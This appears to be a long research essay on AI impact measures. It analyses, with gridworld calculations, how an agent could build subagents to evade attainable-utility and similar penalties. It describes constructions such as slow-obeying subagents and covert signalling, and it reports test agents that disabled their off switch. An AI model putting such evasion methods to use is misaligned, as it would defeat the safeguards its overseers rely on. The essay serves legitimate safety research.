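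Some readers doubted that the penalty had failed in this example. They argued that an agent able to build a machine like this already has a lot of power, and that the penalty was meant to stop it getting that far. Armstrong answered that any capable agent starts with great potential power, meaning everything its best strategy could lead to. The penalty is supposed to stop the agent from turning that potential into actual power, and it fails to do so in the corridor.

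Another objection looks more serious. In a richer world, the agent's best way to pursue an auxiliary reward might be to build a machine specialised for that reward. Using scarce parts to build a general-purpose subagent would then lower many attainable utilities at once, so the penalty would be large. But the agent could recover the parts if the subagent took itself apart on request, so the objection is strongest where assembly is slow or hard to undo.

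### Why rollouts may not help

In the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Krakovna replied that the version with inaction rollouts is the one worth testing, since the stepwise baseline misses every delayed effect without them anyway. When the agent builds a subagent, the rollout from the resulting state includes everything the subagent would do while the agent does nothing, whereas the rollout from the baseline contains no subagent.

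The crude program that waits for two turns fails this test. Suppose the agent's attainable utility would stay at 0.5 along the baseline rollout, but the subagent would reduce it to zero from the third state onwards. With γ at 0.9, the discounted average falls from 0.5 to 0.095, so building the subagent incurs a penalty of 0.405β.

Krakovna gave two reasons why the subagent in the corridor would still escape the penalty. The auxiliary reward is given only if the agent itself reaches the red button, and the subagent goes to the blue one. If the reward counted any robot reaching the red button and the subagent did go there, the rollout would include the visit and the agent would incur a penalty for building the subagent. She concluded that an agent can avoid the penalty only for subagents that achieve none of the auxiliary rewards, and that a designer can choose rewards that any subagent would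 achieve, such as her starting-state reward.

Armstrong accepted that inaction rollouts work like an inaction baseline that starts when the subagent does, limiting how the subagent affects the auxiliary rewards but not how it could affect them. However, he argued in *(In)action rollouts* that the subagent could escape most of this limit too.

A rollout describes a hypothetical future under an assumed policy, π₀. The penalty for building a subagent depends on what the agent could collect if it followed π₀ for τ turns and then switched to pursuing R. The agent can program the subagent to preserve the agent's access to R as long as the agent follows π₀, and to do anything at all once the agent departs from π₀. The subagent therefore behaves well in every future the penalty covers, because the agent follows π₀ in each of them until it switches to R. The agent actually does something else, which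 leaves the subagent almost completely free.

The subagent has more freedom because the rollout value sums attainable utilities before the comparison, so a later gain can offset an earlier loss. Armstrong considered a stricter measure that compares the two rollouts turn by turn, and argued that the same program defeats it.

Krakovna found the proposal hard to follow. She asked how the agent could also be pursuing R if it was supposed to do nothing for ever after building the subagent, and who chose τ. She doubted that a subagent could keep the values right for every auxiliary reward and every τ "unless it does nothing". She also maintained her earlier point that the agent is penalised for building a subagent that achieves an auxiliary reward. Armstrong replied that the switch to R happens only in the hypothetical futures that define the penalty. A subagent that can tell at once whether it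 is in one of these futures can respond to the one reward the agent is pursuing, but one that has to wait τ turns to find out must keep the power to control many rewards in the meantime.

When π₀ is the noop, as it is in an inaction rollout, the subagent can't tell the real world from the hypothetical one, because the agent does nothing in both. Armstrong suggested that the agent could signal to the subagent that it isn't following π₀ by taking an action almost identical to the noop, with a tiny penalty.

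The signal would probably incur a larger penalty than that, because the subagent is part of the environment and a signal that reaches it changes the environment. Suppose the agent signals once and the subagent is then free to destroy the agent's access to R. At that step, the penalty compares a rollout in which the subagent has received the signal with one in which it hasn't, and the subagent destroys the access only in the first. To avoid this, the agent would have to signal on every turn, and the subagent would have to be ready to restore the agent's access to R whenever the signals stopped. The subagent could still become very powerful, but it couldn't irreversibly damage that access without the agent incurring a penalty.

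In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, which combines his posts, Armstrong wrote that a subagent would never be completely free if the rollout policy was inaction. This is close to Krakovna's position. The penalty therefore collapses completely only when the stepwise baseline has no rollouts, or when the rollouts assume a policy other than the one the agent follows after building the subagent. A designer can avoid the second case by using the noop for both the baseline and the rollout.

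### What the argument assumes

Everything so far assumes that the agent optimises the penalised reward. This is nearly true by construction for a planner that scores possible actions with the formula, and for the tabular Q-learning agents in the gridworld experiments. It is much less certain for large neural networks trained by reinforcement learning.

Turner, who proposed attainable utility, later argued that such networks don't generally adopt reward as their goal. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so the system may end up pursuing something else that accompanied reward in training. He has since added a warning to one of his posts about attainable utility, saying that it is a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying goals.

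If Turner is right, an agent penalised for approaching teleporters would probably learn to keep away from them. It would have no particular reason to build a machine that approached them for it, unless training had rewarded something similar. Turner now thinks it more likely than he did in 2022 that a system will pursue reward directly, partly because language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins. He still predicts that ordinary training alone won't produce such a system. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training and gave them opposing beliefs about what their grader rewarded. Later checkpoints tended to favour what they believed the grader rewarded more than earlier ones did. Armstrong's agent needs more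 than this tendency, because it has to predict the penalty for each step well enough to find a plan that incurs almost none.

The agent must also commit the subagent to a policy in advance. If it built a general-purpose machine first and chose the program last, it could briefly set the machine to work on R, so its attainable utility would rise sharply, and the penalty with it. Armstrong's agent therefore designs the policy first and builds the subagent around it, which in the gridworld means installing the program before attaching the legs. Armstrong expected this part of the argument to draw most of the criticism, because an agent might incur a penalty at some intermediate step, and the derivation avoids this by treating the building as one action.

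The subagent in the derivation also has to know which policy the agent is following, and Armstrong assumes that the agent can make its policy visible. Without that assumption, the subagent can't tell whether the agent is pursuing certain auxiliary rewards. Suppose one gives 1 for every step the agent stays switched on, and nobody is about to switch it off. Doing nothing is then an excellent way to pursue the reward, so an agent pursuing it looks just like an agent waiting for its subagent to finish. The subagent would have to leave that reward intact in the real world too.

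The argument is weakest where it generalises from toy worlds. Armstrong reasons that a superintelligent agent should be able to build a subagent without a penalty in most situations, because nobody has proved this impossible. But nobody has proved it generally possible either. He adds that he found workable programs himself, that a capable agent would have many more actions to choose from, and that it only needs to incur a smaller penalty than its alternatives would. These are reasons to distrust the penalty when the agent is very capable, but they don't show how often such an agent could get around it by building a subagent.

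In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves a guarantee that covers agents which spawn further agents. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or switch it off. Nayebi's design ranks five separate utilities in strict order of priority, and one of them is a version of attainable utility for agents that can't observe the whole world. The theorem bounds the probability that the agent violates any of the safety properties, even if it has learned the utilities imperfectly. For the impact utility, such a bound would rule out Armstrong's subagent only if building it changed the agent's measured attainable utility, and his construction avoids changing that measurement.

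## Under the inaction baseline, limits on power become limits on deeds

Armstrong first sorted the penalties by deviation measure and concluded that attainable utility was vulnerable to subagents. Krakovna replied that he should separate the effects of the baseline and the measure. She suspected that the stepwise baseline caused most of the trouble. If so, the twenty billion questions penalty would fail with a stepwise baseline, and attainable utility would be safe with the inaction baseline. The first prediction proved correct. Armstrong examined the second with a general proof, and a week later illustrated the result in a new gridworld.

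### Why the penalty does not collapse

Nothing the agent does after deployment can change the inaction baseline, whereas the stepwise baseline includes whatever the agent has already done. Suppose the agent finishes building a subagent at turn 10 and does nothing from then on. At turn 50, the actual state still differs from the inaction baseline because it contains the subagent and the results of its forty turns of work.

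Twenty billion questions does not need to recognise subagents, because its penalty for a change is the same whether the AI or its subagent causes it. The AI might gain by building a subagent too far away to affect any of the listed facts, but Armstrong points out that it would gain just as much by going there itself.

Attainable utility still refers to the agent through Vₓ(sₜ), so the subagent's abilities count only as far as the agent can use them. This also holds with the stepwise baseline and inaction rollouts.

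### The red and blue buttons

In the gridworld of *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, the task reward is 1 the first time any robot steps onto a blue button. The only auxiliary reward is 1 the first time any robot steps onto a red button. The agent starts 8 turns from the red button. Nothing in this world moves by itself, so the inaction baseline is always the starting position, where the agent's attainable utility is γ⁸, or 0.663 when γ is 0.95.

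Suppose the penalty counts only gains in ability. When the agent is d turns from the red button, it incurs

β · max(0.95ᵈ − 0.663, 0)

which is zero as long as the agent stays at least 8 turns away. A short corridor to the blue button runs right past the red one. If the agent walks down it, it gets closer to the red button with every step, and by the time it stands beside the button it has incurred seven penalties. They add up to about 1.09β, ignoring discounting. With β at 1, that is more than the task could ever pay. The agent can avoid the penalty by taking a long, winding corridor, but this takes 28 turns, so the task reward is worth only 0.95²⁸, or 0.238.

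A subagent can walk down the short corridor in 9 turns. The task reward is worth 0.630 if the agent can build the subagent instantly, 0.377 if building takes 10 turns, and 0.250 if it takes 18. Building one benefits the agent whenever it takes fewer than 19 turns and incurs no penalty.

When the subagent is beside the red button, it is one turn from pressing it, so its attainable utility for the auxiliary reward is 0.95. The agent is still at its starting point, 8 turns away, so its attainable utility is still 0.663. The formula uses the agent's figure, so the penalty is zero. If the agent itself stood beside the button, the penalty for that turn would be 0.287β.

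This works only if the agent cannot direct the subagent. If the agent could shout an order to step onto the red button and the subagent would obey it, shouting would be the best way to pursue the auxiliary reward. The agent's attainable utility would rise to 0.95, and the penalty would be the same as if the agent stood on the button itself. To escape a penalty on gains in attainable utility, the agent therefore has to give up some control over the subagent it builds.

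If the one-way door is removed from the original world, building a subagent becomes the least penalised way to do the task. The door is beside the blue button and keeps robots from going back towards the red one. Without it, the last stretch of the long corridor is fewer than 8 turns from the red button, so the agent incurs a penalty on both routes. The subagent can still take the short corridor without causing a penalty. The agent might therefore build a subagent even if doing so incurred a moderate penalty.

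### What the subagent still cannot do

The inaction baseline does restrict the subagent. Suppose the red button lies across the short corridor, so any robot going that way must step on it. Once the subagent sets off, the agent can best pursue the auxiliary reward by waiting. Its attainable utility rises from 0.95⁷, or 0.698, to 1 as the subagent approaches and presses the button. The penalties for those eight turns total about 1.42β, again ignoring discounting, so the agent does better to send the subagent the long way round.

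The agent can't escape the penalty by building a slow subagent. A commenter on *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* suggested that the agent could build one slightly worse than itself at earning the auxiliary reward, then release it. Suppose the subagent will press the red button in 10 turns. The agent could reach the button in 8, so at first its attainable utility is unchanged. But three turns later, the subagent is only 7 turns from the button. The agent's attainable utility is now 0.698, while the baseline's is still 0.663, so the penalty begins.

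Armstrong changes the auxiliary reward to show how narrow the restriction on the subagent is. The subagent only has to avoid earning the reward, whereas the agent must not become more able to earn it. Suppose a robot earns the reward only if it stays on the red button for an odd number of turns. The subagent can then cross the button if it pauses there for one extra turn. The agent would be penalised for doing the same, even if it planned to stay for an even number of turns, because its attainable utility depends on what it would earn if it pursued the auxiliary reward. From the button, the best way to do that is to leave after an odd number of turns.

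The corridor with teleporters has the same result, and *Appendix* notes that the construction there also works under the inaction baseline. The agent stays two moves from a teleporter, as it was at the start, so its attainable utility matches the baseline. If the auxiliary reward counts any robot on the red button, the subagent must stay off the button, but it can still step onto a teleporter and gain the power that the penalty was supposed to prevent.

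Armstrong describes this change as attainable utility turning into twenty billion questions, because the penalty now limits what happens rather than what could happen. The comparison is rather generous, since Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a list of facts that almost any expansion by an AI would disturb, and auxiliary rewards usually aren't meant to do that. Armstrong expects that a subagent could become very powerful without noticeably raising any of these rewards, then take control of them all. A larger set of rewards would catch more, but it isn't clear how much more. A commenter on *Appendix* doubted that even rewarding every linear combination of a camera's pixels would resemble twenty billion questions.

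### Excess power

Armstrong's proof compares what the agent could achieve with what the agent and subagent could achieve together. Let vₓ(s; π, ρ) be how much of a source of value x results from state s if the agent follows policy π and the subagent follows policy ρ. The subagent's program is a rule, σ, that gives its response σ(π) to each policy the agent might follow. The agent's excess power is

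Pₓ(agent) = max over π of vₓ(sₜ; π, σ(π)) − Vₓ(s′ₜ)

and the pair's excess power is

Pₓ(pair) = max over π and ρ of vₓ(sₜ; π, ρ) − Vₓ(s′ₜ)

In the agent's formula, only the agent's policy can vary, and the subagent responds as its program dictates. In the pair's formula, both policies can vary freely. The pair's maximum therefore includes every combination in the agent's maximum, so

Pₓ(pair) ≥ Pₓ(agent)

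A designer would like to penalise the pair's excess power, but computing it requires a definition of a subagent that specifies whether a rolling boulder counts. The proof concerns whether a penalty on the agent's excess power also limits the pair's.

The formulas in this section follow Armstrong, who subtracts the baseline value from the current value, so a positive difference means gained power. Krakovna and colleagues subtract the other way round, so max(difference, 0) penalises gains in power in Armstrong's posts and losses of power in their paper.

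The absolute difference, which attainable utility normally uses, is the sum of a penalty on gains and a penalty on losses:

|P| = max(P, 0) + max(−P, 0)

The penalty on losses, max(−P, 0), never increases when P increases. Since the pair has at least as much excess power as the agent,

max(−Pₓ(pair), 0) ≤ max(−Pₓ(agent), 0)

This holds for every x, so it also holds for the weighted sum. If the penalty prevents the agent from losing much power, the pair cannot have lost more. The argument requires only that the penalty count losses, whatever Vₓ measures.

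The penalty on gains, max(P, 0), never decreases when P increases, so here the inequality runs the other way. The agent's penalty can be zero while the pair has a great deal of excess power. A weaker limit remains. Let π̂ be the policy the agent actually follows. Since Pₓ(agent) is a maximum over all the agent's policies, including π̂,

vₓ(sₜ; π̂, σ(π̂)) − Vₓ(s′ₜ) ≤ Pₓ(agent)

The left side is what the two will actually bring about, compared with the baseline. If the agent has no excess power, the two will not collect more of x than the agent could have collected from the baseline, though they may still be able to collect much more.

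In the button world, when the subagent stands beside the red button, the agent's excess power is 0 and the pair's is 0.95 − 0.663, or 0.287. The left side of the last inequality is −0.663, because neither robot will press the red button.

The last inequality is also looser than the limit in "twenty billion questions", which compares the world with what would have happened without the AI. In the button world, nobody would have pressed the red button if the agent had done nothing, so the comparable limit would be 0. The limit here is 0.663, the most the agent could have obtained by trying.

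### The robot that gives away its legs

According to the proof, a subagent should not help the agent evade a penalty on lost power. Armstrong illustrates this with a world in which the red button lies off the long corridor, 15 turns from the agent. The agent starts with an attainable utility of 0.95¹⁵, or 0.463, and incurs a penalty whenever it is more than 15 turns from the red button. It can take the long corridor to the blue button without getting that far away.

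If the agent builds a subagent, the subagent can go straight to the blue button while the agent stays where it is. The pair has not lost any power, because the agent is still 15 turns from the red button and can walk there at any time. Building the subagent is therefore not another way round the penalty.

Armstrong then changes one detail so that the subagent has no legs and the agent has to hand over its own. The agent can then no longer reach the red button, and if the subagent acts independently and never goes there, the agent's attainable utility falls from 0.463 to 0. The agent then incurs a penalty of 0.463β on every turn.

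No independent subagent can prevent this. If the subagent won't reach the red button within 15 turns, the agent cannot get anyone there in time, so it incurs a penalty. If the subagent will reach it in time, the agent's attainable utility stays high enough until then. But the reward is available only once, so after the subagent presses the button, the agent's attainable utility stays at 0.

An obedient subagent does prevent it. The agent can always order the subagent to the red button, so the agent's attainable utility stays at 0.463 or above as long as the subagent is close enough. The agent never has to give that order, and can instead send the subagent down the long corridor, past the red button and on to the blue one. The agent could have taken the same route itself, so in this case it gains nothing by building a subagent.

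### Obeying slowly

Attainable utility penalises both gains and losses. To avoid a penalty for gains, the agent needs a subagent that it cannot fully control, but to avoid a penalty for losses, it may need one that obeys. Armstrong's solution to this conflict is a subagent that obeys slowly.

Suppose again that the agent starts 8 turns from the red button and gives its only pair of legs to the subagent. The subagent must then stay within 8 turns of the button and go there if the agent asks, but take exactly 8 turns to arrive. This keeps the agent's attainable utility at 0.663. If the subagent is standing beside the button when the order comes, it waits seven turns before stepping onto it. Armstrong compares this to keeping very little cash on him while carrying a bank card that he could use to get more whenever he liked.

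Armstrong also describes a more general version. With the agent's help, the subagent disables the agent until it can only do nothing or ask for more of some x. As long as the agent does nothing, the subagent keeps each x at or below its baseline value. If the agent asked for more of one, the subagent would provide enough to match the baseline, but the agent never asks. He thinks a sufficiently powerful subagent could both hold each x down and raise it to the baseline on request. The subagent would therefore have a reason to become powerful quickly, since the agent may incur penalties until it does.

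In the extreme case, the subagent is a machine built around the agent. The machine is designed to obey the agent in circumstances that will never arise, and the agent never gives it an order. Armstrong regards this machine as the same agent with a weaker penalty.

The agent also has to keep its attainable utility at the baseline while it builds the subagent. Here too, Armstrong assumes that some program for the subagent, between obstructing the agent and helping it, matches the baseline exactly. The agent can easily become less able to pursue x by letting the subagent take it apart. Whether a subagent can make the agent more able to pursue x depends on x. Building the subagent may also use up materials or block the agent's path, and the subagent then has to make up for that loss.

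The inequalities hold for any subagent, but the claim that an agent can build one with the right program is still a generalisation from toy worlds.

### Three measures compared

Armstrong summarised his results in *Subagents and impact measures* (2020). Combining his tables gives:

| Measure | Can the agent build a subagent without a penalty? | Does this neutralise the penalty with the stepwise baseline? | Does this neutralise the penalty with the inaction baseline? |
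|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility | Probably | Yes | Mostly |

The stepwise column is the same for all three measures because the agent can choose to do nothing once the subagent is running. The other entries depend on how each measure works.

Twenty billion questions penalises changes to a list of facts about the world outside the AI. An AI can therefore build a subagent inside its sealed box without a penalty, as long as none of those facts changes. When the subagent starts changing them, the penalty counts the changes in full.

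Relative reachability penalises the agent when states become harder to reach. Building a subagent need not make them harder to reach, provided the description of a state leaves out details about the agent and its subagents. Once the subagent exists, the inequality for lost power applies, so the agent and subagent together cannot cut off more states than the penalty on the agent allows. They can still become more powerful, which relative reachability was not meant to prevent.

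For attainable utility, "probably" is needed because building a subagent usually makes the agent more powerful. The agent has to find a way of building one that doesn't, and Armstrong has shown only that this is possible in some cases. "Mostly" is needed because the penalty uses an absolute difference, which limits both lost and gained power. The limit on lost power still applies to the agent and subagent together, but the limit on gained power now restricts only what they actually do.

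These entries assume that each measure uses its usual way of summarising differences. Armstrong notes that the result depends on whether the penalty counts gains as well as losses, rather than on whether it measures reachability or attainable utility. Relative reachability would therefore share attainable utility's weakness if it used the absolute difference, and attainable utility would avoid that weakness if it penalised only losses. He still thinks subagents undermine the purpose of attainable utility much more, since it was supposed to limit the agent's power.

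Krakovna's prediction was therefore about half right. The inaction baseline keeps the penalty from collapsing, and attainable utility still protects against lost power. But attainable utility doesn't protect against gained power, even though that protection was the main reason for using the absolute difference.

Turner discussed the comparison between attainable utility and relative reachability in the comments on *Subagents and impact measures*. One idea was to replace the auxiliary rewards with one reward for reaching each state, which would make attainable utility resemble relative reachability. This change alone would not help, because the penalty would still count gains. The exchange ended with the point that both measures have the same formal problem with excess power, although attainable utility is meant to keep power low and relative reachability is meant to keep it high.

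### The cost of penalising only losses

Turner and colleagues found that using the inaction baseline and penalising only lost power, the two choices the table might seem to favour, each caused a failure. They tested agents in five gridworlds, where the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model. The standard version of attainable utility, with the stepwise baseline and the absolute difference, passed every test. When the researchers changed it to penalise only losses, the agent disabled its off switch, because staying on did not reduce any attainable utility. When they used the inaction baseline instead, the agent left the switch alone but put the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt.

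Their version of relative reachability used the inaction baseline and penalised only losses, and it failed both of those tests. Offsetting is the easier failure to fix, since undiscounted reachability prevented it in the tests by Krakovna and colleagues. But their agent still disabled its off switch. That combination of baseline and penalty is the only one that did well in all three of their side-effect worlds and resists subagents in Armstrong's analysis, but it does not ensure that people can turn the agent off.

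Penalising gains as well may not be enough if the agent can build subagents. An agent that expects a shutdown could accept it and leave behind a subagent that pursues the task without earning any of the auxiliary rewards. A penalty on the agent's gains would not discourage this, because the agent would not have gained any ability to pursue those rewards. Nayebi's impact penalty uses the absolute difference with a stepwise baseline, and the definition of corrigibility Nayebi adopts separately requires any subagents the agent builds to respect shutdown commands too.

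## Is recognising the starting state enough?

Krakovna proposed her starting-state reward in the comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, to catch subagents that achieve none of the other auxiliary rewards. The agent earns it for reaching any state except the one before it created the subagent. Without a subagent, the inaction rollout stays in that state. With a subagent, the rollout includes a different state at least once, so the penalty is above zero. She added the important condition that doing nothing must not be enough to earn the reward.

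Armstrong objects that this requires a general definition of a subagent, which is a fair objection to Krakovna's original wording. A program that computes a reward for leaving "the state before subagent creation" has to detect when a subagent comes into existence, so it needs a rule for whether a half-finished robot counts, or a boulder that the agent has set rolling. Krakovna replies that the designer only needs to recognise the starting state. This removes the difficulty, because the program can treat all other states alike, whatever they contain.

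Armstrong also objected that an agent may still prefer to build a subagent if doing so incurs a smaller penalty than the useful alternatives. He thought the penalty might be smaller than for almost any other action, because a subagent can adjust the auxiliary rewards much more finely than ordinary actions can. Krakovna agreed that the comparison matters, but said she had only wanted to show that building a subagent does not avoid penalties. She added that the penalty would reflect whatever the subagent did in the rollouts. Armstrong replied with a link to his argument that a subagent can get round rollouts too. Neither put numbers on the starting-state reward.

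### The reward in a static world

The proposal is easiest to test in a static world, where nothing changes unless the agent, or something it has built, acts. The auxiliary reward is 1 for getting the world into any state other than the starting state, s₀, and γ is 0.95. As with reachability, the value of a state is γᵏ, where k is the number of steps until the world is outside s₀, so every other state has value 1.

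From s₀, the agent can leave in one step, for example by moving to the next square:

V(s₀) = γ = 0.95

V(s) = 1 for every other s

If the agent does nothing in s₀, the world stays in s₀, and the discounted average along the rollout is 0.95. If the agent moves one square and then does nothing, the world stays in the new state, and the average is 1. If the agent builds a subagent and then does nothing, the world passes through many states, but each of them contains the subagent and so none of them is s₀. The average is again 1. The penalties, before multiplying by β, are:

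- one harmless step: 1 − γ = 0.05
- building a subagent: 1 − γ = 0.05

The formula of Turner and colleagues, which compares actions and not states, gives γ − γ², or 0.0475, for both.

The designer could instead give the reward on every step the world spends outside s₀. The value of s₀ is then γ/(1 − γ), or 19, because the agent loses only the first step's reward. The value of any other state is 1/(1 − γ), or 20. The penalty rises to 1 but is still the same for the harmless step and the subagent.

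For this reward, a designer who distrusts attainable utility could instead score what will actually happen if the agent does nothing more. The rollout from s₀ then scores 0, because the world never leaves s₀, and a rollout that starts outside s₀ scores 1. This score depends only on what happens, regardless of who causes it, and it also gives the step and the subagent the same penalty, which is now 1.

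These figures support Krakovna's claim. Building a subagent incurs a penalty under every version of the reward, and the calculation doesn't need a definition of a subagent. The reward also blocks Armstrong's method of building one without a penalty. His derivation assumed that neither building nor doing nothing earns any auxiliary reward by itself, but here building does earn some. A subagent that dismantles itself on the next turn is too late to prevent the penalty, because the world has already left s₀.

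Krakovna is therefore right about whether the designer must define a subagent to penalise building one, at least for an agent still in its starting state. But the penalty depends only on whether the world has changed, not on how much. Krakovna and colleagues had criticised the unreachability measure for the same fault, which they call magnitude insensitivity.

### What else the agent could do

The corridor with teleporters shows the effect of this fault. The agent can build a subagent in 10 turns and have it press the blue button 3 turns later, or walk to the button itself in 100 turns. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, the task reward is worth 0.95¹³ (0.51) under the first plan and 0.95¹⁰⁰ (0.006) under the second.

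Suppose the designer uses the stepwise baseline and adds the starting-state reward at full weight. Both plans take the world out of s₀ on the first turn, by moving either a spare part or the agent itself, so each loses 0.05β once. This equal loss can make doing nothing better than either plan, but it cannot change which plan is better. The agent gives up walking when β exceeds about 0.12, and gives up building the subagent when β exceeds about 10. A designer who raises β enough to prevent the dangerous subagent plan will therefore also prevent the harmless walking plan.

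Switching to the inaction baseline doesn't reverse the order. The agent then incurs a penalty of 0.05β on every turn that the world is outside s₀. If the world never returns to s₀, these penalties add up to β after discounting, under either plan. The agent stops walking when β exceeds 0.006 and stops building when β exceeds 0.51.

Krakovna expected the subagent's effects in the rollouts to determine the size of the penalty. This works only for effects that change some auxiliary reward. The only other reward in the corridor is for reaching the red button, and the subagent never goes there. Although the subagent can learn to teleport, the total penalty for building it is still 0.05β.

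The designer could do better with many narrow rewards. Suppose the state is described by 1,000 facts, and each fact has a reward, weighted 0.001, for making it differ from its starting value. If the designer scores these rewards by what actually happens, a step to the side that alters one fact incurs a penalty of 0.001. A subagent that later alters 400 facts incurs a penalty of up to 0.4, less a discount for the delay. The penalty now depends on how many facts change, although the designer still hasn't defined a subagent.

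Armstrong is therefore right that the penalty for building a subagent has to exceed the penalties for useful alternatives, which the starting-state reward doesn't ensure. The designer doesn't necessarily have to identify subagents, since counting consequences can also separate a large change from a small one. But a list of a thousand facts has the same main limitation as the similar "twenty billion questions", because a subagent that has learned to teleport but hasn't yet changed anything else on the list adds hardly more to the penalty than a step to the side does. Counting consequences therefore isn't enough if the penalty is supposed to limit unused power.

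### Outside the static world

The calculation so far assumed that the world stays still, that the agent has not yet acted, and that the state description includes the subagent. The next table drops these assumptions one at a time. It uses the stepwise baseline with inaction rollouts, γ = 0.95 and the one-time version of the reward. "Attainability" means that the designer scores what the agent could achieve, and "events" means that the designer scores what will happen if the agent does nothing more. The figures are before multiplying by β.

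| Situation | Harmless step, attainability | Subagent, attainability | Harmless step, events | Subagent, events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static world, still in s₀ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| World changes by itself every turn | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| World first changes by itself after ten turns | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Agent has already left s₀ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Description misses the subagent until it acts ten turns later | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.60 |

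Suppose the world changes by itself, for example because a clock on the wall shows the date and time. One turn after deployment, the world has left s₀ and never returns to it, whatever the agent does. The rollouts with and without a subagent earn the same reward, so the difference is zero. This violates Krakovna's condition, because the agent achieves the reward by doing nothing.

Some penalty remains if the world stays still for a while before something changes it. If events move the baseline rollout out of s₀ after m turns, the rollout scores γᵐ, so the penalty is 1 − γᵐ, which is 0.05 for one quiet turn and 0.40 for ten. If somebody has a one-in-ten chance of walking in on each turn, the expected penalty is about 0.34. How strongly the penalty deters the agent then depends on how busy the room is, which is unrelated to how dangerous the subagent is.

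The designer could repair this by comparing the world with the state it would have reached by now without the agent. This is reasonable, but it gives up the proposal's main attraction, which is having to recognise only one known state. The designer would have to predict a sequence of states or, where events are random, a probability distribution over sequences. That requires the same model that the inaction baseline needs.

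The agent can take one harmless step, incurring a penalty of 0.05β, before it starts building the subagent. By then, both the baseline state and the actual state are outside s₀, so the stepwise comparison shows no difference. Restarting the reward at the beginning of each task does not prevent this, since the agent can always begin the task with a harmless step.

The designer might instead update the reference state each turn, and reward leaving the state the world was in before the latest action. Each action that changes anything then incurs a penalty of 0.05β. If we ignore the discounting of later penalties, walking down the corridor for 100 turns incurs 5β, and building a subagent for 10 turns incurs 0.5β. Once the subagent is running, the agent does nothing and incurs no further penalty. The agent can therefore reduce its total penalty by having something else act for it.

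Krakovna's original wording would avoid both results by referring to the state just before the subagent exists. But the program would then have to recognise when a subagent comes into existence, which is what Armstrong objected to. Her answer to him therefore works only for the agent's first action.

No practical description covers everything. Suppose the designer's description records where the agent is and which buttons are down, but not which objects are in the alcoves. The agent can build a subagent there without changing the description, so the penalty begins only when the subagent changes something the description covers. If this happens j turns later, the penalty for building is γʲ by events and (1 − γ)γʲ by attainability. For a delay of 100 turns, these are 0.006 and 0.0003, compared with 1 and 0.05 for stepping to the side. The agent therefore incurs a far smaller penalty for building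 a subagent that waits 100 turns than for moving one square.

*Tackling the subagent problem*, a preliminary post, argues that an imperfect definition of a subagent gives the agent a reason to build one that the definition doesn't cover. An imperfect description of the state has a similar effect, because the agent gains by building in any place the description leaves out. The gap in the description is probably easier to close, though, because a designer can add a sensor to the alcove without first solving the philosophical problem of what an agent is.

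However, each added detail might also change by itself. Including the air currents in the alcove would reveal a subagent there, but the world would also leave s₀ at once, as it does with the clock. The designer needs a set of facts that normally stay the same but that a subagent could hardly avoid changing. Choosing them requires some idea of what subagents are made of and where an agent might put one, though not a complete definition of a subagent. In a gridworld, a subagent is made of three robot parts, while an agent with internet access could make one from a few lines of code on somebody else's computer.

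### What a designer can observe

Krakovna's reply requires the designer to identify the starting state reliably, and Armstrong did not dispute in the exchange that this is possible. It is trivial in a gridworld, because the program that runs the gridworld stores its complete state. Agents built on language models mostly act through tools, which are functions that send requests to other software and return its replies. Whether anyone can identify the starting state then depends on who controls that software.

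Comparing the current state with the starting state works well when the designer controls the whole environment. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use business software, runs each task in an isolated copy of the software. It compares the databases before and after the task and lists every record added, deleted or altered. The designer specifies the expected changes for each task, and the agent fails if there are any others. One unexpected change counts as heavily as a thousand, much as it would under the starting-state reward. But the list of expected changes makes the check far more useful than that reward, because the agent can do its job without a penalty. However, somebody has to write such a list for every task, and impact penalties were supposed to make that kind of work unnecessary.

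Checks of this kind catch real damage. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured unauthorised changes by 11 leading models on 201 simulated office tasks. The models made such changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs where they achieved the goal. The risk was highest when instructions were ambiguous, but the rate was still 8.4% on unambiguous tasks that contained some other trap. These changes were ordinary mistakes, not subagents. The same checks would detect a subagent only if it left a trace in the simulated software.

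Live services seldom allow a comparison of their state before and after an agent acts. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) examines what happens when an agent's program fails halfway and the agent rewrites it and runs it again. Measuring the harm requires the state of the service before and after the recovery, so the experiments use AppWorld, a set of simulated applications whose runs can be replayed exactly. *Planarian* (2026), which is about undoing agents' mistakes, argues that any system for restoring an agent's surroundings has to cover remote state as well as the agent's own machine, and keep the two consistent. A starting-state test would also need to cover both, because otherwise the agent could avoid detection by putting its subagent on a rented server.

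*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) concludes that existing impact measures apply only to fairly simple environments, such as gridworlds, because the measures require observable states. Osogami also found little research on impact measures for agents that see only part of their surroundings. Nayebi's (2025) version of attainable utility is one of the few exceptions.

Better reasoning does not make up for missing observations. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, considers a request that reaches a server and takes effect, after which the reply gets lost. The agent sees a timeout. It would have seen the same timeout if the request had never taken effect:

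O(s_commit) = O(s_no-commit)

O(s) is what the agent observes when the world is in state s. If two states produce the same observation but require different actions, no policy that relies on that observation alone can guarantee the right action in both.

The same problem arises for a program that computes the starting-state reward from the tool's replies. Suppose the agent asks a hosting company to run a copy of the agent every night, and the request times out. If the program treats a timeout as no change, the agent incurs no penalty for a subagent that may well exist. If it treats every timeout as a change, the agent incurs the full penalty even when the request that timed out was a failed attempt to book a meeting room. The program could instead use the probability that a request took effect, but if that probability is 0.3 for both requests, the expected penalty by events is 0.3 for the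 subagent and for the meeting room.

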